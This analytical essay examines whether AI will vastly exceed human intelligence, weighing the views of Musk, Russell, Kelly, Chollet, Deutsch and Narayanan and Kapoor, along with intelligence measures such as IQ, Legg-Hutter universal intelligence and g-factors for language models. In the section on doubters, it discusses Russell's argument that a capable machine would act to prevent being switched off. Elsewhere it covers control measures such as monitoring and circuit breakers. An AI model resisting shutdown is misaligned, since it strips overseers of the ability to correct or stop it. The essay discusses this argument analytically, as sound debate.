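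Unlike the chess champion, a superintelligence would have no record of past games. The chess argument shows what to expect from a vastly smarter system pursuing a known goal on a task where performance far above human level is possible. But it cannot show that such a system is coming or which tasks allow such performance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also points out that a novice who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still entirely predict its behavior off the board, where he knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

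People can state some limits on a superintelligence in advance. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows roughly 240 million times, to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's starting position more precisely than the size of an atom, so a superintelligence could not predict its path much further than a good physicist could.

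### What an explanation of doubt can prove

Pride, a narrow scale and the limits of prediction could all lead someone to doubt the gap, but none of them shows that the doubt is mistaken. A patient who finds a lump has a strong motive to believe it is harmless, and most lumps are harmless. Her doctor should discount her opinion because of that motive if he has nothing else to go on, but once he has the biopsy result, her hopes are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Similarly, a researcher's pride would be a reason to give less weight to her bare opinion, but it would not refute any argument she made.

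Some reasons to discount expert opinion also don't depend on guesses about motives. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) points out that expertise in building practical AI systems, such as search engines, does not make scientists experts at long-term forecasting. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly cites the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that distinguished elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible and very probably wrong when they call something impossible. The law is appealing partly because people like to retell the failed dismissals and forget the physicists who were right that perpetual motion is impossible. Even if the law is reliable, it supports only the claim that a vastly smarter machine is possible, not Musk's claim that there would be one.

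Vinge's limit cannot explain why researchers disagree with Musk, because it applies to both. Someone who cannot imagine a superintelligence cannot list its powers either. Yudkowsky says the same about his own imagined superintelligence. He writes that when a person pictures what it would say, "it is only your own mind talking", and he concedes that his examples of vast minds come from fiction. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that an AI with a completely different design from the human mind might behave in ways people cannot foresee. That is a fair reason to be careful with such a system, but not to expect one harmful act over another. The explanation that researchers judge intelligence on a scale made only of people has the same weakness, because Musk has no experience of superhuman minds either.

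The explanation from pride applies to experts in particular, but people who believe in a vast gap have motives too. A company can raise more money if investors think its product will soon be smarter than everyone. In Shanghai, Musk himself gave the gap as a reason for Neuralink. Pride can also lead people to believe in superhuman AI. In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that if he had computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. He said he believed in the Singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it." He also wrote a parody in biblical verse in which everyone sees the Singularity through his own profession. Vinge the mathematician finds it unknowable, Hanson the economist finds it fast but predictable, and Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts it above everything else. If the parody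 is fair, training may shape these opinions at least as much as pride does.

Musk has faced such a charge himself. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether his worries about AI were authentic (Schilling 2018, *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*). Musk replied that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI (quoted in Morris 2018, *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker*). This was a much better answer than calling Pinker vain, because others could check Pinker's statements for the mistake. Days later in Austin, Musk again talked about the experts' motives.

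### What the doubters say

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, collected the arguments that experts use to dismiss the risk from superintelligent AI. The arguments also appear in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he based on one of the book's chapters. Russell is writing about the danger of superintelligence, not how far it would exceed human intelligence, so only some of the arguments bear on whether researchers fail to imagine it.

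A few of these arguments do look like failures of imagination. Russell has encountered the claims that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and that machines will never kill millions of people because none has done so yet. Both assume that future machines will resemble the ones people already know, which is the habit Turing described. Russell also cites the argument that the concerns are overblown because no physical quantity can be infinite. This is a logical error rather than a failure of imagination. AI could vastly exceed human intelligence without being infinitely intelligent, just as light has a finite speed but travels about a million times faster than an airliner.

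Russell writes that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off". This resembles the mistake about the webcam. A person who learned that someone planned to switch him off would immediately think about how to prevent it, and a smarter machine presumably would too. Russell adds that people can no more switch off such a machine than beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

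The comparison with AlphaGo is imperfect. AlphaGo is nearly unbeatable at Go, but anyone who could reach its power supply could turn it off. Foreseeing a shutdown wouldn't be enough to prevent it, just as a condemned prisoner may foresee his execution and be unable to stop it. To avoid being turned off, a system would have to be as capable in the world as AlphaGo is at Go, and whether it could be depends on the returns to intelligence.

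Other critics accept that a machine could be very capable but deny that it would be dangerous. Pinker trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with serious risks. LeCun says AI will not have destructive emotions unless people build them in, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the harm it was doing. Russell answers that a machine will try to preserve itself as a means to almost any goal, and that it can understand a harm without having any reason to avoid it. This dispute is about what a highly intelligent machine would do, and the critics evidently have no trouble imagining one.

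Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. His reply works well against the claim that no comparison is possible, but it doesn't fully answer Kelly's argument because it doesn't show how to measure a vast lead.

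The AI researcher Andrew Ng has likened worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell responds that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. In another of Russell's analogies, retold by TIME, aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they get an out-of-office reply. Both analogies show that a distant danger can require early preparation. Ng could reply that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas researchers do not yet know what a superintelligence would look like and might prepare for the wrong thing. But his comparison is a judgement about timing, and a person can imagine superintelligence clearly while thinking it is a century away.

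Doubts about when AI will surpass human intelligence are easily mistaken for doubts about how far it will surpass it. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, once surveyed experts on when superintelligence would arrive and counted the answer "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objects that his headline could just as well have said that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

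The best example for Musk's side comes from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University. Its report on life in 2030 says there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell found no argument or evidence for this in the report, and asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. If Musk's accusation is right, we would expect experts to dismiss the idea without giving a reason, as they did here. However, the sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", so it may refer to film robots rather than to software that outdoes people at research.

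Russell's account of the report also weakens Musk's accusation. He suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what look like attacks, which is a different motive from pride in one's own intelligence. He also writes that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. If he is right, public denials had been very rare before then, though some researchers may have denied the possibility in private.

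### Telling a failure of imagination from a disagreement

A researcher's low estimate of the gap is not by itself evidence that she has failed to imagine a larger one. She may expect progress to slow because experiments take months, and raise her estimate if someone finds a way to run them in days. Even if she turns out to be wrong, her estimate rests on a reason that others can check.

A researcher's doubts would be more suspicious if he kept them after the reasons he gave for them had failed. Suppose someone said in 2015 that machines would not far surpass people because they lacked the intuition that Go requires. After AlphaGo, he said that Go had never needed much intuition, and he was just as confident as before. He might have had other good reasons all along, but if he did the same after the next two results, it would be fair to conclude that the reasons he gave were not what convinced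 him.

Yudkowsky's webcam example suggests an experiment. One group of researchers would estimate what thousands of Einsteins could achieve on a hard problem if they thought about it for several decades. Another group would estimate what a machine with the same abilities and data could achieve with the same amount of thinking. If the second group gave much lower estimates, the difference would be due to the word "machine", and that would be good evidence of a failure of imagination.

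Pride is harder to test as an explanation. If it causes the doubts, people should doubt AI most in their own field, so a mathematician might accept that machines will far surpass translators and programmers but not mathematicians. But she also knows better than outsiders what makes mathematics hard, and that alone could produce the same doubts. One could compare working mathematicians with former ones who know the work equally well but no longer depend on it for their standing. If the former mathematicians had much weaker doubts, pride would become the more likely explanation.

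If researchers' forecasts were consistently too low, that would show that they underestimate AI, but not why. Musk's story about AlphaGo is a single case, and in the same interview he greatly overestimated AI. He predicted that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle essentially all driving and be at least 100 to 200 percent safer than a person, which did not happen. He had seen fast progress and expected it to carry over to a problem that proved harder, which explains the error without any theory about his psychology. Researchers who underestimated AlphaGo may likewise have watched Go programs improve slowly for years and expected that to continue.

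## The case that no vast gap is coming

People who doubt that AI will far exceed human intelligence have very different reasons. Some argue that no machine can outdo its makers, and others that people with good tools will keep up with any machine. Refuting the first argument does not refute the second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect AI to do to the world, and finds the most variety among those who expect it to take over many human tasks without bringing radically new capabilities. Some of these experts think machines will automate only part of human work, while others think machines will replace people almost completely.

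### Whether people can make something smarter than themselves

Ma's objection in Shanghai was the simplest. In the transcript by Boreham and Ding, he says that "according to the science" humans can never create another animal smarter than humans. Bloomberg's edited version has "another thing" instead of "another animal", which clearly covers computers. Ma named no scientific result. He said that people cannot even make a mosquito, and that he had never seen a computer invent a human being.

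He seems to have thought that makers can pass on only the abilities they have. But teachers often have students who surpass them, and evolution produced humans without having any intelligence to pass on.

When Ma asked for an example of people making something smarter than themselves, Musk chose chess and Go. He said that an ordinary phone could crush the world chess champion, that AlphaGo had beaten the Go master Lee Sedol 4–1, and that a later program had beaten AlphaGo 100–0. That program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself, according to Yudkowsky in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

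Musk's examples prove that people can build a machine that beats everyone, including its builders, at a difficult mental task. AlphaGo Zero is the best example because it learned without human games, so its skill could not have come from human masters. One such case refutes the rule that makers always outperform their machines, but it leaves open whether people can build a machine that outperforms them at everything.

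Ma accepted that computers beat people at games. He said that only a stupid person would race a car on foot, and that playing Go against a computer makes as little sense. He even expected machines to become "much more clever" than people. But he thought that only people are smart, which in his sense requires experience. AlphaGo Zero is a problem for this distinction because it learned entirely from the experience of its own games. Ma may have meant the experience of living, but then he needed to say what living teaches that a machine could not learn in some other way. His example was love. He said machines do better wherever there is order and logic, but people love one another for no reason. Perhaps no machine will ever love that way, but one could still design better rockets than any engineer, and the claim that a vast gap is coming is about that kind of performance.

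### One ability or many

Kevin Kelly thinks there are many kinds of mental ability, not just the two that Ma distinguished. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks artificial minds will be equally mixed. He expects them to exceed people in many respects and to think in ways not found in nature, just as aeroplanes fly in a way no bird does. He would call such minds different from us rather than smarter.

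Kelly's denial of a common scale does not by itself rule out a machine far better than people at every mental ability that matters. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the idea that all minds fall on one line, but it maintains that a system can make silly mistakes on easy tasks and still have outstanding general intelligence. To rule out a machine that is better at everything, Kelly needs another of his arguments, that engineers always face trade-offs, so a device that does everything will do each thing worse than a device built for that purpose. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything that human does.

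Trade-offs matter most when space or money is short. A penknife's screwdriver is worse than a proper one because the whole knife has to fit in a pocket. A data centre can hold as many specialized programs as its owner can pay for, plus one that decides which to use. Yudkowsky of MIRI similarly writes that it matters little whether people picture a system as a hundred agents or one, provided it pursues goals coherently.

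AI has also become less specialized since Kelly wrote. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are themselves sceptical about superintelligence, describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality" in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Each rung reduces the programming effort needed to apply a computer to a new task. Large language models, for example, have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program. This trend is hard to reconcile with Kelly's expectation that many of the new minds would be specialized for particular jobs.

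Kelly's better question is what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence, if there is one. He gives no reason to think the limit is close, but he is right that people who expect a vast gap should answer the question. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, which finds his arguments unconvincing, notes that the subtitle of his essay implies superhuman AI will not happen. Kelly's essay supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet shown it will happen.

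### Thinking without experiments

Kelly also denies that greater intelligence would bring much greater achievements. He uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers do not contain enough data. Someone has to run the experiments, many of which give contradictory results and require further experiments. He adds that thinkism is popular with "guys who like to think", which applies Musk's accusation of pride to the believers.

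Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks intelligence is a collection of devices, each of which uses knowledge about certain problems to handle them, and that it is a fallacy to treat it as a boundless power that can solve any problem. People gain such knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world, and a faster algorithm does not remove the need for the tests. This view fits Pinker's remark, quoted by Morris, that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the AI threat. If AI is a collection of separate devices, a self-driving car is a fair example of it, but Musk's reply assumed that AI can become general.

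The gap claim requires only that AI have much more power than people, not boundless power. Yudkowsky also replies in MIRI's essay that he knows of no major technical writer on his side who thinks an AI could solve problems independently of its environment. Both sides can therefore agree that a superintelligence would need experiments, but they disagree about how much faster than people it would learn from them.

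Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model of this. A researcher chooses which of many hypotheses to test, and a fraction *r* of them would lead to progress. With probability *β*, which stands for her intelligence, she picks the best one. Otherwise she picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. Her chance of success on each test is therefore

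*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

Luuk gives the superintelligence a *β* of 0.9 and an ordinary competitor a *β* of 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, their chances of choosing a productive one are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches ninefold but never exceeds it, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1. Both also have to wait for each test to finish. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser took 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were quick, and 902 units in the physical setting, where each test lasted 100 times as long.

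The model supports Kelly and Pinker on one point, since slow experiments would hold back even a perfect scientist. But the ceiling of nine comes entirely from setting the ordinary competitor at 0.1, and nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. When Luuk used a competitor that chose almost at random, the ceiling rose to 1,000 and the superintelligence was up to 82 times faster. Intelligence also cannot shorten a test in the model, whereas good scientists often find a quicker experiment or notice that someone else's data already contain the answer.

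### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, also thinks that intelligence cannot do much on its own. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that belief in an intelligence explosion misunderstands both intelligence and how self-improving systems behave. He saw intelligence as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. Aaronson, a computer scientist who was annoyed by the essay but found some of its criticism valuable, summarizes Chollet as saying that most intelligence is in the culture and not in individuals.

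Chollet said that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson considers the theorem trivial in this context, and Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to explain why. That average includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In such a world, the next toss after a thousand heads in a row is as likely to be tails as heads, so learning is useless. In the real world, some methods work in far more situations than others.

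A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule is more general. It starts with no information about the coin, and after *M* heads and *N* tails it gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds, and the rule adapts in the same way to any other bias. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky ranks a method called Solomonoff induction above people, because it would learn any pattern that a short program can produce. No real computer could run it, but the examples still show that generality comes in degrees, and nothing in the theorem implies that humans have the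 most.

Yudkowsky answers the octopus argument by pointing out that people have walked on the Moon, where no octopus could go and for which evolution never prepared anyone. He answers the culture argument with AlphaGo Zero. Human Go players depend on teachers and centuries of recorded games, and the original AlphaGo began with those records, but AlphaGo Zero learned without them and played better. This is convincing for Go, where the program knew all the rules and could play as many games as it needed, whereas people had to learn the rules of nature by trial and error, which took much longer. Still, machines can learn from culture too. Developers train language models on a large share of what people have written, so if most intelligence is stored in a civilization's knowledge, these models can draw on more of it than any one person can.

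Chollet's position on self-improvement is milder than his essay's title suggests. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but that it does not usually lead to an explosion, because when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He sees this in science, where he thinks spending has grown exponentially while progress has been steady. The philosopher David Thorstad has also questioned the growth that an intelligence explosion would need. But steady progress can still produce a vast gap. A tree that grows 30 centimetres a year is 30 metres tall after a century. Chollet's bottlenecks are a reason to expect the gap to open slowly, but they would prevent it only if they stopped progress near the human level.

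He has since given a reason to think progress might stop there. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" between experience and what one learns from it. He says this ratio has a best possible value, so raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and eventually further improvement makes hardly any difference. According to Towell, Chollet thinks the human ball is already quite round. Machines would be faster and have a larger working memory and perfect recall, but people can get most of those benefits from tools such as notebooks and databases.

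Towell accepts that people learn efficiently but denies that a notebook makes up for a small working memory. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but she can still think about only about seven at a time. If a pattern depends on all 500 together, she may never see it. His example is AlphaFold, the program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from how its many parts interact. Researchers had worked on that problem for decades with supercomputers and had not solved it.

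Some of the evidence has also changed. Towell cites scores of about 85 percent for people and much less for AI on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a solver generalizes from a few examples. But in December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first version of the test. This does not settle how efficiently the model learns, because it had trained on far more material than any person sees in a lifetime. The test also could not have shown a vast lead, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

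The larger problem is that Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how efficiently a system learns, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns performance. Suppose two students learn equally well from each book, but one has read a hundred books and the other a million. They are equally intelligent by Chollet's definition, though the second could be far ahead by Bostrom's. So Chollet could be entirely right that humans are close to the best possible conversion ratio, and AI could still far exceed them at science and engineering.

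### Whether any idea is beyond people

The British physicist David Deutsch also thinks that humans are near a limit, though for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He draws on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Computers therefore differ in speed and capacity but not in what they can compute. Deutsch thinks that minds capable of explanation are alike in the same way, so an artificial one could be faster than a person and remember more, but could not have an idea beyond human understanding.

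If Deutsch is right, Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is wrong. An example from Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI helps to show why, although he uses it to argue the opposite. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky says the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. But a bright person from 1517 could learn how gases behave in a few weeks, and a chimpanzee never could. On Deutsch's view, people facing a superintelligence would be like the person from 1517.

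His universality holds only with unlimited time and memory. In The Technium, Kelly objects to the same theory of computation because no real computer has unlimited amounts of either, and in practice delay can be a matter of life and death. Suppose a machine produced an explanation ten million pages long. A person who read 100 pages a day would need about 274 years to finish it, so she could not take in the whole explanation even if she could understand every page.

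Deutsch could reply that good explanations are usually much shorter than the search for them. Students can now learn in one course what took Einstein years to work out. If a superintelligence's discoveries were like that, people could follow its results but not keep up with its research. In a day, it might discover something that people could learn in a year but would have needed a century to discover themselves. That would be a vast gap in performance, even if anyone could eventually understand any idea. Deutsch's claim is also a conjecture, because the theory of computation covers carrying out steps, not understanding them.

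### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor question the comparison itself. They call AI a normal technology, meaning a tool that people can and should keep under control. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In particular, they reject graphs like Yudkowsky's because nobody has defined the quantity they are supposed to show.

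Narayanan and Kapoor propose to look at power instead of intelligence, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and technology, now including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Human ability is therefore not fixed by biology, and it will rise as AI improves. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

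The history is accurate, but it doesn't show that intelligence matters less than technology. A chimpanzee with a library and a workshop would not build a steam engine. Humans could accumulate technology because their brains were already good enough to invent it and to learn it from one another, and even then it took them many thousands of years. A mind better at inventing might have needed much less time.

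Comparing AI with people who use AI has a further problem. A person with an AI can match it by copying its answers, and will do worse than the AI alone only if she overrules it when it is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that this already happens in chess, where the human member of a team can hardly do better than defer to the program. A grandmaster who plays whatever move the computer recommends will win, but he contributes almost nothing. If the same became true of medicine, engineering and military planning, people with AI would still be as capable as AI, but that would do little to reassure anyone worried about control.

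Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on deferring to AI being the best policy in only a few real tasks. They give two reasons to expect this. First, the main human weakness is slowness, which decides chess games but does not matter in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. Second, some outcomes are partly random, which limits how accurately any person or AI can predict them. They think people are already close to that limit in areas such as forecasting elections.

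They are probably right that randomness limits some kinds of work, but they would need to look at many more tasks before calling such limits typical. Mathematics has no randomness of this kind, because a proof succeeds or fails for reasons that better thinking can uncover. Much of engineering and programming seems closer to mathematics than to an election. Humans also have weaknesses other than slowness. A person can run out of working memory, miss a connection between two fields because she knows only one of them, or never have the right idea.

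Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They deny, however, that a very capable system must become a powerful one. People who fear superintelligence mostly see no hope of keeping power from such a system, so they try to make sure it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit that power with audits, constant monitoring, permissions that cover only what each task requires, and circuit breakers that shut a system down when it crosses a safety threshold.

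They also expect powerful uses of AI to arrive slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades of a similar cycle of trial and improvement, because mistakes on the road can kill people. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Electricity brought factories little benefit for almost 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

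*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. The objection is a good one where the gap is concerned, because electricity spread gradually, but power stations could not design better power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve its own methods without limit, though they think AI research is more likely to be automated gradually. If it is, AI could end up far ahead of any unaided person and still take decades to change the economy. Their essay makes a serious case that people could live safely with such a gap, but its case that no such gap will appear is much weaker.

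### LeCun's objection to language models

As of 2026, Yann LeCun still holds that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. He thinks a system trained mainly to predict text cannot learn enough about the physical world, or plan well enough within it, and he wants researchers to build systems that learn how the world behaves from richer data such as video. If he is right about language models, the companies that rely on them will have to change direction, and a vast gap may take longer to arrive, but his argument does not imply any limit on what the better systems could do.

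LeCun's claim about language models is also becoming harder to test. Developers have added images, software tools and a great deal of trial-and-error training to systems that began as language models. If a later version of these systems reaches human level, LeCun and his opponents could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the kind of system he meant.

The table sets out which of the five premises each sceptic rejects.

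| Premise | Who denies it | Who doubts or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine intelligence share a common scale | Kelly, Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor | Ma, who separates "clever" from "smart"; Chollet, who denies that intelligence is general |
| The best humans are far from the upper limit | Deutsch, for what people can understand; Chollet, for how efficiently they learn | Kelly; Narayanan and Kapoor, for most real tasks |
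| AI would keep improving well past human level | Ma | Chollet, who expects bottlenecks; LeCun, for language models only |
| Much greater intelligence brings much greater ability to get things done | Kelly, Pinker | Chollet; Luuk; Narayanan and Kapoor, who would restrict what AI can do |
| Doubters lack imagination or are too proud | Nobody argues against it directly | Kelly, who suspects the believers of overrating thought |

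## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

The claim that AI will be "vastly smarter" than people requires a scale that measures the intelligence of both, and Kelly denies that one exists. A ranking would not be enough, because it would not show the size of the gap. The finishing order of a marathon shows who was fastest, but not whether the winner was one second or half an hour ahead.

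### Why an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning

An IQ score gives a person's position in a ranking, not the distance between her intelligence and other people's. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people and convert the results so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 percent of people her age. This doesn't mean she is 30 percent smarter than average, because the procedure doesn't measure that. If testers ranked all eight billion people and fitted the ranks to the usual bell curve, the person at the top would have an IQ of about 195, no matter how many more questions he got right than the runner-up.

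On the same curve, fewer than one person in 10^780 would have an IQ of 1,000. No population is large enough to rank a machine that way, so the score has no defined meaning. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) imagines an extended scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200, and warns that IQ doesn't work like this. The order is reasonable, but the numbers are invented, so the gaps between them aren't evidence of anything. The same is true of the line in Yudkowsky's lectures.

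### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which can be a person or a program, takes actions in an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. In a chess environment, for instance, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this description. The agent's universal intelligence is then

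Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the agent and Υ(*π*) is its score. *μ* is an environment in *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

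Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, even though the formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

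Unlike IQ, the measure gives each agent a number that doesn't depend on how anyone else performs, and it applies to both people and machines. It also gives narrow systems sensible scores. Deep Blue, which can only play chess, would score very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score. Because much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses, they wonder whether some learning algorithms might already have scored higher than a person in 2007.

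Nobody can find out, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. But a test could still use a random sample of environments and estimate the rest. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, just as a recipe is shorter in a language that has a single word for "make a white sauce". In the formula, the reference machine, a theoretical computer that runs the programs, determines this language. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher, but expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor if the reference machine was simple.

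Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large. For an agent that always presses the left button, they show how to choose a reference machine that gives enormous weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses left but gives no further reward once it presses anything else. With that machine, the agent scores almost as high as possible, while the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original choice can fall almost to the bottom. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their reference machines are contrived, but ruling them out would require an agreed account of which machines are sensible, and Leike and Hutter see no sign of one.

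Even a perfect solution to that problem would not give Musk the distances he needs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments are more complex than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that are simpler. Molecular biology surely takes more than 100 bits to describe. If two agents did equally well in simple environments, but only one could cure most diseases, their scores would be nearly identical. A machine could therefore be vastly better than people at everything they care about and score only slightly higher on this measure.

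### One main factor in test scores

The other approach is to start from test results and see whether one number summarizes them. For people, one number works fairly well. Those who do better than average at verbal reasoning also tend to do better at numerical reasoning, and the same holds for nearly every pair of mental tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and explained it by a general factor he called *g*. It is calculated as a weighted average of a person's test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the differences between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, a statistical measure of how much scores differ. The rest comes from more specific abilities and from chance.

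Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. It could be a real property of the brain, such as processing speed, or it could arise because abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history. Calculating *g* cannot settle the question. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes a warning that any set of tests whose correlations are all positive will support a general factor, whether or not that factor corresponds to anything real.

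Several researchers have done the same analysis on AI models, with benchmarks in place of mental tests. Judged by how much of the variance one factor accounts for, AI ability looks more unified than human ability. Krakauer analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and found that one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In an earlier analysis of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, the figure was about 66 percent.

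But part of the reason is that the models come from different years. If children aged 6 to 16 took tests of reading, arithmetic and sprinting, the older ones would do better at all three, so a strong general factor would appear even though reading has little to do with sprinting. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the models' age alone doesn't explain the factor. Size may explain much of what remains. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, finds that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appears to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns separated size from ability, the resulting estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better.

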